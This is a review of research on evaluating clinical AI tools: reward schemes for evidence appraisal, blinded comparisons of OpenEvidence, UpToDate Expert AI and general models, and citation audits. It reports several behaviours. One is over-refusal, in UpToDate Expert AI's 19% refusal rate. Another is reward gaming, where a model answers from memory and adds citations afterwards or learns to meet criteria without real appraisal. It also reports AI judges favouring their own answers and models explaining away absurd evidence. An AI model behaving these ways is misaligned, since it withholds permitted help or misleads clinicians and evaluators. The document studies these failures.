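The result suggests that preferring stronger types of study can help a model answer medical questions. It doesn't show that the model learned to judge certainty, because the tests scored only its answers, not how it described the evidence. The levels are also much cruder than GRADE. A badly run trial scores higher than an excellent cohort study, and a systematic review gets the top score even if it concludes that the evidence is very uncertain. A model could therefore do well on this reward and still always write "reduces", however uncertain the evidence is.

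Zhang and colleagues came closer to rewarding appraisal. With clinicians' help, they wrote criteria for five steps of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the conclusion. The appraisal criteria cover whether the model represents its sources correctly, points out conflicts between them and states when the sources don't answer the question. A language model scored each step during training.

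In a model with 4 billion parameters, the appraisal score rose from 26.1 to 48.5 out of 100. Average accuracy on seven medical tests reached 61.2%, compared with 56.5% when training rewarded only correct final answers. In a smaller model, leaving the appraisal criteria out of the reward lowered the appraisal score by 9.35 points and hardly changed most other scores, so the effects of training were fairly specific.

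It is less certain whether the models were learning to appraise evidence, because the appraisal score used the same criteria as the training. The criterion for uncertainty also requires much less than GRADE does. When the evidence is weak, an answer can meet it with one explicit hedge, even if the hedge doesn't match the level of certainty. As the criterion is written, an answer with no hedge fails even when the evidence is strong and a plain statement would be correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to meet the criteria while still making unsupported claims.

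However, their method of choosing criteria would be useful for GRADE. They dropped any criterion that sample answers met more than 95% of the time, because it couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. The same rule would exclude Gumus's lenient criterion for the certainty level.

### Rewarding fidelity to a source

Some developers reward a model for staying close to its sources, which requires no expert rating of the evidence. Rewarding only correct answers can make citations less reliable. When Chen and colleagues did this, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or one that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and add references afterwards.

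They then gave credit for a correct answer only if the passages cited for each claim supported that claim. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy stayed at about 75%. *EvidenceRL* (2026) also rewarded answers that were consistent with the supplied evidence, and found fewer hallucinations and lucky guesses.

This kind of reward checks whether a passage supports a claim, but not whether the passage itself is reliable, so a claim can pass by accurately reporting a small, badly run trial. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their automatic check may miss omitted caveats, which would include a missing "may".

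*Faithfulness vs. Safety* tested what models do when the evidence makes no sense. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions from MedEvidence, the earlier test based on Cochrane reviews, along with the trials needed to answer them. They changed only the treatment, replacing it throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illegal substance such as mustard gas or heroin. They put the resulting 809 questions to nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

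Without the trials, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the altered treatments than about the real ones. With the trials, they mostly gave the answer that would have been correct for the original treatment, even when the new one was poisonous. Up to 80% of the responses about toxic substances showed no sign that anything was wrong. Some models noticed a problem but explained it away, including one that suggested a SIM card might be a flat, possibly absorbable material.

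Simple remedies had little effect. When the researchers told the models to be sceptical, the replacements still raised the average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. The team also tried giving two smaller models either warnings from another model that had screened the evidence or their own earlier answers from memory. Both additions made the smaller models slightly more cautious, but the models still tended to follow the supplied trials. A model with extra medical training was no more sensitive to the replacements.

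The study probably exaggerates the danger in ordinary use. The models were asked what "these studies" found, so reporting the result was a correct literal answer. A made-up word also looks much like the name of a new drug, and the stronger models of late 2026 may behave differently. But a doctor who read that injecting a bowling ball prevented infection would question the paper before reporting its result, and most of these models didn't.

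Mo and colleagues conclude that the solution probably lies in training. Rewarding fidelity alone could make the problem worse, since a claim that heroin improved an outcome would earn the full reward if it matched the cited trial. Adding GRADE would help with weak evidence but not necessarily with absurd evidence, because its five reasons for rating down concern the studies and their results, not whether the treatment makes sense. Human reviewers would exclude a trial of bowling balls as a treatment before rating any evidence, so published reviews contain almost no examples of this kind. Developers who train on those reviews would have to add cases in which the right response is to doubt the source.

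## Two blinded comparisons of clinical AI tools with opposite results

SciConBench and *EvidenceAgentBench* compare an AI's answers with published reviews. Researchers can instead ask doctors to rate answers from several products without telling them which product each came from. This works for almost any question a doctor might ask, including those no review covers, but the result depends on what the doctors notice and value.

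Two blinded studies from June 2026 compared clinical AI tools with general models and reached opposite conclusions. In one, from the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health, doctors rated general models such as GPT and Gemini above OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. In the other, led from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), doctors preferred OpenEvidence to the general models.

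Each team took its questions from doctors who were already using one kind of product, and that kind of product won. The source of the questions can't fully explain the opposite results, though, because the UCSF team also found OpenEvidence ahead on questions from HealthBench, a public test from OpenAI on which the NYU team had found it well behind.

### The NYU test with clinicians' own questions

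The first version of the NYU study, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, used only public tests. *Nature Medicine* published a heavily revised version on 12 June 2026 and released the referees' reports and the team's replies as a *Peer Review File*.

The main addition was a test with 100 questions that clinicians had typed into NYU's own secure version of GPT during routine care. The team gave the questions to six systems: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI and Google AI Overview. Three physicians, chosen at random from a group of twelve in the US, rated each answer without knowing which system had written it, for a total of 1,800 sets of ratings.

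The physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. A 1 for safety meant the answer was dangerous or missed critical warning signs, and a 4 for clarity meant it was exceptionally clear and easy to skim. The physicians also flagged harmful content and hallucinations.

The table gives the average ratings, along with scores on the two public tests that TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports:

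| | Clinicians' questions (1 to 4) | MedQA (exam questions) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | – | – |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 88.4% | 61.3 |

On the clinicians' questions, the three general models scored higher than the other three systems, and all the significant differences were between these two groups. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI therefore did about as well as the free summary that Google puts above its search results. However, every system averaged more than 3, and the team counted scores of 3 and 4 as acceptable.

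OpenEvidence had the lowest score for clarity, 2.84. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge, but their data only partly support this. If the overall score is the plain average of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the other three, which is still below the general models' overall scores.

The raters' notes also point to missing content. The team sorted 101 notes on low-scoring answers into types of error, and a note could count towards more than one type. For OpenEvidence, 15 notes mentioned incomplete content, 12 mentioned missing safety-critical information and 13 mentioned disorganised writing. These counts are only a rough guide, because the notes were optional and the team chose the error types after reading them.

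### UpToDate Expert AI's refusals

UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the questions. Google AI Overview refused 6%, and the other systems refused between 1% and 3%.

These refusals may explain much of UpToDate Expert AI's low average. The team excluded refusals when it collected notes on low-scoring answers, which suggests that raters gave them low scores. If every refusal scored 1 on all four dimensions, the average for the questions that UpToDate Expert AI did answer would be:

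(3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81 = 3.68

That would put it level with the best general models. If refusals scored 2 on average, the figure would be 3.44, slightly below them. The notes fit this explanation. UpToDate Expert AI had 20 errors in them, about the same as GPT-5.2 (21) and Claude Opus 4.6 (19), while OpenEvidence had 52.

So UpToDate Expert AI's main problem may have been refusing to answer too many questions rather than answering badly. A refusal is less useful than a good answer but safer than a wrong one, because the doctor knows to look elsewhere.

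### Harm flags and agreement between raters

The systems did not differ significantly in how often raters flagged harmful content (p = 0.55) or hallucinations (p = 0.42). But with only 100 questions, the test could have missed an important difference. For example, if one system had given harmful answers to 3 questions and another to 9 different ones, the difference would not have been significant in a standard paired test (p = 0.15).

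The raters often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.10 to 0.20. Vishwanath and colleagues call this "fair" and note that 89% to 95% of scores were within one point of each other. That standard is easy to meet on a four-point scale, since two raters who each chose 3 or 4 at random would always be within one point.

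Agreement was better on whether an answer was acceptable. Measured with a version of kappa called PABAK, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.83. For a yes-or-no judgement, PABAK is twice the share of agreement, minus 1, so raters agreed about 78% to 92% of the time.

Low agreement makes any single rating unreliable, but the ranking can still be sound because each system received about 300 ratings on each dimension. All 12 physicians also ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

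*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, who thinks ratings of this kind favour general models because those models write more fluently. More ratings wouldn't correct for that preference if all the raters shared it. But Ghassemi also considers the clinicians' questions the most compelling part of the study.

### The exam questions and HealthBench

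The results on the two public tests are much weaker evidence. Claude beat OpenEvidence by 3 questions out of 500 on MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The team also collected the general models' answers in February 2026 but used the clinical tools' answers from September to November 2025.

HealthBench scores depend heavily on the grader. In the first version of the study, GPT-4.1 was the only grader and gave OpenEvidence 74.3 and UpToDate Expert AI 75.2. In the published version, three models graded by majority vote, and the scores fell by 12 and 14 points, although the tools' answers were apparently the same.

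The three judges on the panel were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same general models that the team was testing. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, examined whether models favour their own answers. They had eight models answer the 620 questions from the UCSF study and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. They measured self-preference as:

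self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. A majority vote limits the effect of this self-preference, since a model's own vote is only one of three. But each general model had a judge of its own on the NYU panel, and the clinical tools had none.

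### The referees' objections

Peer review greatly improved the study. One referee pointed out that OpenAI had made the HealthBench test, the model that graded it and the model that scored highest. The referee also noted that the general models might have been trained on both public tests, and that no physician had checked any of the results. In response, the team added the clinicians' questions and the grading panel. The questions had never been public, so no model could have been trained on them.

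The referee still wasn't satisfied with the panel and asked Vishwanath and colleagues to treat the physicians' ratings as the primary evidence. They agreed, and now describe HealthBench as supplementary.

The referee also objected that the team had typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand but reached the general models through an API, a direct connection for software. Websites can have hidden settings that change the answers. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the clinical tools offered no public API. The referee then suggested matching the answers for length or format. The team declined, because length and format are part of what a doctor gets from each product. This is a good reason not to shorten the answers, but the websites could still have affected what the answers contained.

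In response to other objections, the team removed a statistical comparison of the two clinical tools, as a group, with the three general models, and limited its conclusion about specialised training to "particular tasks". It also acknowledged that it hadn't assessed the systems' speed or the quality of their citations. Leaving out citation quality is a large omission because doctors use these products partly for their citations.

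OpenEvidence later complained that the team had added the clinicians' questions only after the referees criticised the public tests. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, confirmed this in the review file. But it is hardly a fault, since referees are supposed to ask for better evidence. The team knew the earlier results when it designed the new test, however, which is one reason it matters that the raters were blinded.

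### Real-POCQi and its 620 questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used questions that US physicians submitted to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. The researchers left out follow-up questions and tasks such as translation, and had Claude Opus 4.6 reword each question slightly to protect privacy. Their benchmark, Real-POCQi, has 620 questions from 30 specialties. One asks how soon after delivery doctors should repeat a blood sugar test in women with prediabetes.

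In the study, 149 practising physicians from 36 states compared answers to questions in their own specialty. They saw two answers side by side, in identical formatting and without product names. On each of five dimensions, they rated one answer as much better or somewhat better than the other, or the two as about equal. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

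The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

On accuracy, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two about equal in 40.3%. The win difference was therefore 30.3 percentage points. Even a trivial advantage can count as a win, so this doesn't mean that OpenEvidence was 30% more accurate.

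The table gives each system's win difference against the other three, in percentage points, from the main analysis of 100 physicians who saw the answers without citations:

| | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
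| Verifiability | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence led on every dimension. It stayed ahead in all the further analyses, but the size of its lead on accuracy and verifiability varied a good deal:

| OpenEvidence's win difference | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 24.7 | 26.2 |
| Answers shown with citations | 35.7 | 59.7 |
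| HealthBench questions instead | 14.1 | 25.3 |
| Counting only "much better" as a win | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| OpenEvidence's answer was the longer one | 35.9 | 43.5 |
| OpenEvidence's answer was the shorter one | 17.2 | 28.1 |
| Raters with an OpenEvidence account | 33.8 | 40.6 |
| Raters without an account | 22.6 | 33.7 |

The last four rows combine answers with and without citations.

The ratings probably reflect general impressions more than careful checking. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and judge them on five dimensions. OpenEvidence's largest lead in the main analysis was for source quality, but the physicians in that analysis couldn't see the citations and had to judge the sources from the text alone.

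Agreement between physicians was modest here too. When two physicians compared the same pair of answers, their weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four dimensions and only 0.09 on verifiability. Feng and colleagues call the first four values moderate to high, which overstates the agreement.

### OpenEvidence's part in the UCSF study

None of the UCSF study's authors is affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, helped design the data collection, emailed the survey to physicians and paid those who took part. It also provided its own answers through an API that it doesn't offer to the public. The API has no version number, so outsiders can't confirm that it gave the same answers as the product doctors use.

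OpenEvidence also proposed the study. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that the company approached the researchers three days after the NYU paper came out. The researchers released their results less than two weeks later.

Feng and colleagues wrote the statistical plan before seeing the data, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. They also published all the questions, answers and ratings. These steps make it unlikely that anyone manipulated the analysis, but they can't correct for the choice of questions or raters.

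The bigger concern is that the raters may have favoured OpenEvidence from the start. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. Physicians who like the company may have been more willing to respond, and regular users might have recognised its style even without its name. Recognising the style can't explain the whole result, because physicians without an account also preferred OpenEvidence, by 22.6 points on accuracy. But they also chose to answer the company's email, so they too may have been inclined to like it.

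### Why the two studies disagree

The results probably conflict partly because the two studies drew their questions from different sources. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If other doctors do the same, each study mostly used questions that suited the kind of product that performed better in it.

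Eric Oermann, the senior author of the NYU study, told Palmer that his colleagues had asked GPT short questions, whereas the OpenEvidence questions were far longer. The random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues list doesn't fit this description well. Each is a single sentence or phrase, such as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease". The full NYU set isn't public, so others can't compare the two sets of questions.

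The two studies also got opposite results on HealthBench, so the questions aren't the only cause. On 187 HealthBench questions, physicians in the UCSF study still preferred OpenEvidence, though its lead on accuracy fell from 24.7 to 14.1 points. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence was at least 14 points behind every general model on the same benchmark. The two teams used different samples of HealthBench, but the grading probably mattered more. Physicians compared pairs of answers in the UCSF study, while AI judges applied fixed criteria in the NYU study. According to Kucharski, OpenEvidence complained that it had scored 20% worse on one HealthBench item because it didn't use a particular email header.

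A simple preference among AI judges for general models doesn't explain the difference either. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models generally ranked OpenEvidence first. They ranked the other tools much less reliably, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

Matching raters to their specialties is a strength of the UCSF study, since a cardiologist is more likely than a dermatologist to notice a mistake about heart failure. Feng and colleagues suggest the matching may help explain the different results. But neither team had matched and unmatched physicians rate the same answers, so there is no evidence of how large the effect is or which systems it favours.

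Newer general models probably don't explain the opposite results. Two of the three general models in the UCSF study were newer than those in the NYU study, which should have helped the general models. The third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was in both studies, and it beat OpenEvidence in the NYU ratings but lost to it in the UCSF comparisons. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but nobody outside the company can tell without version numbers.

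GPT's results suggest that answer length affected the ratings. GPT-5.2 was one of the best systems in the NYU study, while GPT-5.5 came last on every dimension in the UCSF study. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Its win difference on accuracy was −23.2 points when its answer was shorter and 2.1 points when it was longer. Length may not have caused the whole difference, because GPT-5.5 may also have given longer answers to the questions it answered best. Even so, some physicians probably rated short answers as less accurate because they were short.

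Feng and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to see the answers with or without citations, so the comparison is fair. OpenEvidence was ahead in both groups, and citations increased its lead. The NYU team gave no credit for good citations in its scoring.

The two comparisons used different rating scales, which could make a lead look larger or smaller but wouldn't normally reverse it. Small differences between answers can disappear when physicians score each answer separately, because most good answers get a 3 or a 4, but they can produce a large share of wins when physicians compare answers side by side.

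The choice of dimensions is more likely to affect the ranking of the tools. The NYU raters scored clarity, on which OpenEvidence did worst, while the UCSF raters scored source quality and verifiability, which are among OpenEvidence's selling points. The disagreement on accuracy may be smaller than the headlines suggest. In one reply to the referees, Vishwanath and colleagues describe OpenEvidence's correctness as comparable to that of the other systems, although elsewhere they report that the systems fell into the same two groups on all dimensions.

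How the teams collected OpenEvidence's answers may also have affected the results. Feng and colleagues used the company's API because copying answers from its website can damage the formatting or cut off text. The NYU team had to use the website. Any damage from copying could explain part of the low clarity score and the complaints about disorganised and incomplete answers, but neither team tested this.

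It would be fairly easy to find out which of these factors matter most. Another team could have the same physicians score the published Real-POCQi answers one at a time on the NYU scale. If OpenEvidence still scored highest, the scale wouldn't explain the conflicting results.

### The dispute over general and specialised models

OpenEvidence criticised the NYU study's tests, alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, and called for *Nature Medicine* to retract the study and apologise. According to Spichak, the company says that the NYU team had asked for access to its API for a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules. The paper's first version discloses that Oermann consults for Google, whose Gemini model did best on the clinicians' questions. Both studies therefore have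 commercial ties, but the company that won the UCSF comparison had a much more direct role in producing the data.

The company's criticism of public tests is reasonable, but it also advertises its own scores on them. In 2025, it announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company announced another on MedQA in September 2026, along with three new models for its product. Both June studies therefore tested older versions of OpenEvidence.

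The two studies can't settle whether specialised medical AI is worth building, though people on both sides have treated the results as evidence about it. The researchers compared finished products, so they can't tell whether a difference came from medical training, the collection of sources, the underlying model or the way the product lays out its answers. The general models could search the web in both studies, and the clinical tools are themselves built on language models that their makers don't describe in detail.

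Clinical tools did better than general models on safety in a third test, NOHARM, from a research network called ARISE. The test uses questions from real consultations with specialists and rates the harm each possible recommendation could do. Palmer reports that four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence but not UpToDate Expert AI, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. Most of the errors were omissions of critical recommendations.

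This result doesn't contradict the NYU finding on harm, because 100 questions were too few to detect a difference between, say, 3% and 9%. It comes from researchers unaffiliated with the companies, though they relied on those companies for API access. But NOHARM measures whether advice is dangerous, so a tool could do well on it and still explain the evidence poorly.

### UpToDate's articles and the certainty of the evidence

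Neither June study compared an AI's answers with UpToDate's human-written articles. The UCSF study didn't include any UpToDate product. The NYU study included UpToDate Expert AI, but the raters judged its answers from their own knowledge, not against the articles it draws on. A comparison with the articles would have shown whether the tool reported them faithfully and whether the refusals were justified, which depends on whether the articles cover the question.

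UpToDate's publisher told Spichak that the NYU study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The UCSF study lacked one too. Neither team asked physicians to rate a human-written answer alongside the AI ones, so the results can't show whether a doctor would do better asking an AI or looking up the topic in a curated reference.

Neither study measured whether the answers conveyed the GRADE certainty of the evidence. A physician with two minutes to compare two answers might easily call "reduces hospital admissions" and "may reduce hospital admissions" equally accurate, and find the first clearer, even if the evidence supports only the second. A high-quality source doesn't guarantee high-certainty evidence, because an authoritative journal can publish a trial too small to settle the question.

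OpenEvidence later addressed certainty more directly with EvidenceGrade, launched in July 2026. This feature uses a language model to give each answer a letter grade based on factors such as study design and the strength of the results. Unlike a GRADE rating, the letter covers the whole answer, so it can't show that the evidence is stronger for one outcome than for another.

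## AI answers checked against curated references and cited papers

The physicians in the two blinded studies judged AI answers from their own knowledge. A stricter check is to compare each answer with a written source, either a curated reference such as UpToDate or the papers the answer cites. Few studies have compared AI answers with curated references, and those studies are small. Researchers have studied citations more, and they consistently find that OpenEvidence cites real papers. But a real paper may not support the sentence that cites it. In an October 2026 audit of Google's AI Overviews, the cited pages supported about 57% of the statements that the researchers could check.

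### OpenEvidence's errors on drug questions

Five researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reviewed the published research on OpenEvidence and tested the tool on a selection of drug questions. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy* by mid-June 2026, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a blog post for health librarians in Wisconsin. The university's School of Pharmacy described the findings in September. Smith (2026), in *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool*, reports that OpenEvidence made mistakes in its dosing advice for a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose, and that it summarised research that didn't apply to a question about managing miscarriage.

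A pharmacist can catch a wrong dose by looking up the drug in a database. Misapplied research is harder to catch, because the paper exists and the summary of it may be accurate. The reader has to open the paper to discover that it doesn't answer the question. This mismatch is a more extreme form of what GRADE calls indirectness.

The Wisconsin team ran a selection of queries, so its examples show what can go wrong but not how often. OpenEvidence claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use the tool, so even a rare dosing error could reach many patients. Smith reports that Jessica Bergsbaken, one of the researchers, advises people to use AI tools "in tandem with other resources".

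### Comparisons with reference answers

Few other studies have tested OpenEvidence on drug information. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes a PubMed search that found only two such studies. The search apparently missed the Wisconsin paper, so the real total is a little higher.

In one of the two studies, Ipema and colleagues asked five chatbots 30 questions that drug information pharmacists had already answered. Three pharmacists scored the answers out of 25 for completeness, freedom from false information, supporting evidence, appropriateness and relevance. OpenEvidence had the highest average of the five chatbots, 17.82, followed by ChatGPT with 15.72. All five scored significantly lower than the pharmacists' original answers.

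This is good evidence that people who specialise in such questions still answered them better. But pharmacists wrote the human answers and pharmacists did the grading, so shared ideas about what makes a good answer may explain part of the difference. Readers also can't tell from the total score what went wrong, because an answer with a false statement can lose as many points as one with inadequate references.

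In the other study, Surbaugh and Moeller asked four AI tools how to start long-acting injectable antipsychotics and what to do when a patient misses a dose. OpenEvidence was right 95% of the time and ChatGPT 40%. OpenEvidence made one error, which implies that it was asked about 20 questions. With so few questions, its true error rate on this kind of question could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. Most of the tools' mistakes were about missed doses.

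In October 2026, Doximity, a clinical AI company, published a much less independent test of AI models on medication doses. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company's own dose verification tool outperformed general models. Doximity had an interest in that outcome, so the result deserves little weight until someone else repeats the test.

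*Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* compared chatbot answers about cancer drugs taken by mouth with a reference set, statement by statement, much as SciConBench does with Cochrane conclusions. Copilot's answers covered a median of 61.1% of the relevant information and Gemini's 73.8%. Both chatbots typically made slightly more statements than the reference set contained, so short answers don't explain the gaps. Some of their statements must have covered other material.

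Accuracy was high in the same study, but it seems to describe mainly the statements that matched the reference set. Both chatbots gave their least complete but most accurate answers to a question about precautions when taking the drug. If an answer correctly lists three of five precautions, everything in it is accurate, but the patient doesn't learn about the other two.

The format of the human-written text also affects how well AI answers match it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on questions from Cochrane reviews and clinical guidelines. Accuracy was about 90% on the American Heart Association's structured recommendations, but 60% to 70% on systematic reviews and on guidelines written as continuous prose. UpToDate also presents its evidence in prose, so models may score closer to the lower range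 on it. The accuracy gap may also partly reflect differences in question difficulty between sources.

Philip and Kurian's review for librarians is one of the few direct comparisons of OpenEvidence with UpToDate's text. They asked both products about cervical screening guidelines for patients aged 18 to 30. When they asked OpenEvidence again a month later, from the same account, the answer included 10 new references. OpenEvidence also tends to assume that the user practises in the United States, so a Canadian doctor has to mention Canada to get more relevant guidance. One question can't show which product is more accurate. Because OpenEvidence's answers can change, a comparison applies only to the answer given on that day, whereas everyone who opens an UpToDate article between updates reads the same text.

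These comparisons measured accuracy, completeness or general quality, and none of the scores shows whether an answer conveyed the certainty of the evidence. Researchers could test this by asking an AI tool about a sample of UpToDate's graded recommendations and checking whether it changed "we suggest" to "we recommend". Maida and colleagues did something similar with endoscopy guidelines, but this test would score the strength of the advice and the certainty of the evidence separately.

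### Whether the cited paper exists

A doctor without access to a curated reference can still check an AI answer against the papers it cites. A cited paper may not exist, may be a poor source for the question, or may not support the sentence that cites it.

Invented papers are mainly a problem for models that write references from memory. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* describes a test on a birth defect of the penis in which two reviewers tried to trace every citation:

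| | Citations | Fully verifiable | Fabricated | Guideline named too vaguely to trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 3 | 0 | 34 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 4 | 13 | 20 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The reviewers counted any article they couldn't find as fabricated, so the true number of fabrications may be a little lower. Gemini fabricated no citations, but a doctor could hardly use the ones it gave, since most mentioned a guideline without enough detail to find it.

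Newer models still cite sources that reviewers cannot fully verify. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, reviewers could fully verify about 62% of the journal articles and 36% of the books that one version of GPT-5 cited.

Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest check of OpenEvidence's references in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*. They gave the tool 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. If the citations are independent and none was fabricated, the tool's true fabrication rate is very unlikely to exceed 3 / 4,979, or about 1 in 1,700.

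OpenEvidence has a near-zero rate of fabricated citations because it retrieves real papers before it writes. This rate confirms that the retrieval works, but it doesn't measure whether the answers interpret the papers correctly.

### Whether the paper is a good source

Lotan and colleagues also found that most of the papers OpenEvidence cited were recent and came from high-impact journals, whose articles other researchers cite often. These are reasonable signs of quality, but a paper with both is still a poor source if it studied a different disease from the one in question.

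Models can make this mistake. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), a study of AI for rare diseases, researchers told three models to give a PubMed number for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577 different numbers, of which 78.9% belonged to papers from unrelated fields and only 15.3% to clinically relevant ones. The relevant share was lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (11.8%) and DeepSeek-v3 (10.4%).

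A doctor who looked up one of those numbers would find a real paper and might not read far enough to notice that it was about something else. The researchers consider this worse than giving no citation. That is fair if the reader only checks that the paper exists, but a reader who looks at the title would often spot the problem. The models were working from memory, so we can infer little about OpenEvidence from the result, but it shows why testing only for fabricated papers can give a misleadingly good score.

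AI systems have difficulty finding the right paper even when they can search for it. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), researchers took 659 clinical claims from published texts, removed the citation from each, and asked AI systems to suggest the missing source. One claim was about how far the hormone gastrin must rise in a particular test to diagnose a gastrinoma, a type of tumour. CaBot, the team's own system, could search a database of clinical papers, and its top ten suggestions included the right paper for 54% of the claims. Without the database, the figure was 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 27% for OpenAI's o3.

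The test is somewhat too strict, because several papers may support the same claim, but it counted only the one the original writer chose. Librarians used a similar standard in *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, checking whether a chatbot's references also appeared in evidence packets librarians had prepared for the same questions. A match with an expert's choice is more informative than a journal's reputation, but a paper that doesn't match isn't necessarily bad.

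### Whether the source supports the sentence

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built a system called SourceCheckup to check automatically whether the sources cited in AI answers support the claims. They asked five leading models of the time 1,200 medical questions and collected more than 40,000 pairs of a statement and a source. GPT-4 judged whether each source supported its statement, and agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

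At a 12% disagreement rate, the doctors might have changed the labels on about 4,800 of the 40,000 pairs. As with SciConBench's judge, these disagreements would affect the overall rate mainly if more of them went in one direction than the other.

SourceCheckup tested models that are now old. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, which a great many people use today. In September 2026, they entered 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, word for word, and got an overview for 96.4% of them. One question and its answer show how all three checks can give different results.

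A parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake and cited real web pages for this, but none of them gave that advice. The citation therefore failed on support, even if the pages were excellent sources on head injuries. A parent who saw the link and didn't open it would reasonably have assumed that the advice came from that page.

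The instruction might still be right, but the parent would have to check another source to find out, which the citation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How often Google's citations held up

Agnoli and colleagues split the overviews into 24,060 statements and checked them with HallOumi, a classifier trained to compare statements with documents. They could score 12,175 of the statements. The rest had no citation or cited a page that the software couldn't retrieve. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the scored statements as supported by the cited pages.

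The classifier was too strict. When people checked 100 statements by hand, they agreed with it on 81, and in 16 of the other 19 they found support that it had missed. After correcting for these errors, the researchers estimated that 56.7% of the statements had support. Because the correction relies on a small sample, this estimate could easily be off by several points. Even if the true figure were ten points higher, about a third of the statements would lack support.

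Agnoli and colleagues describe the uncorrected rate as a lower bound, but their scoring also pushes the rate up. When a statement cites two pages and the software can retrieve only one, the statement counts as supported if that page supports it. If the page doesn't, the researchers set the statement aside, because the missing page might have supported it. Statements with a missing page can therefore raise the support rate but cannot lower it.

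Many statements had no citation to check. Factual claims without one made up 20.8% of all statements, and 327 overviews cited nothing at all. Overviews without citations were more common for riskier questions:

| Risk if the answer is poor | Overviews with no citations |
|---|---|
| Low | 6.4% |
| Medium | 8.1% |
| High | 17.6% |

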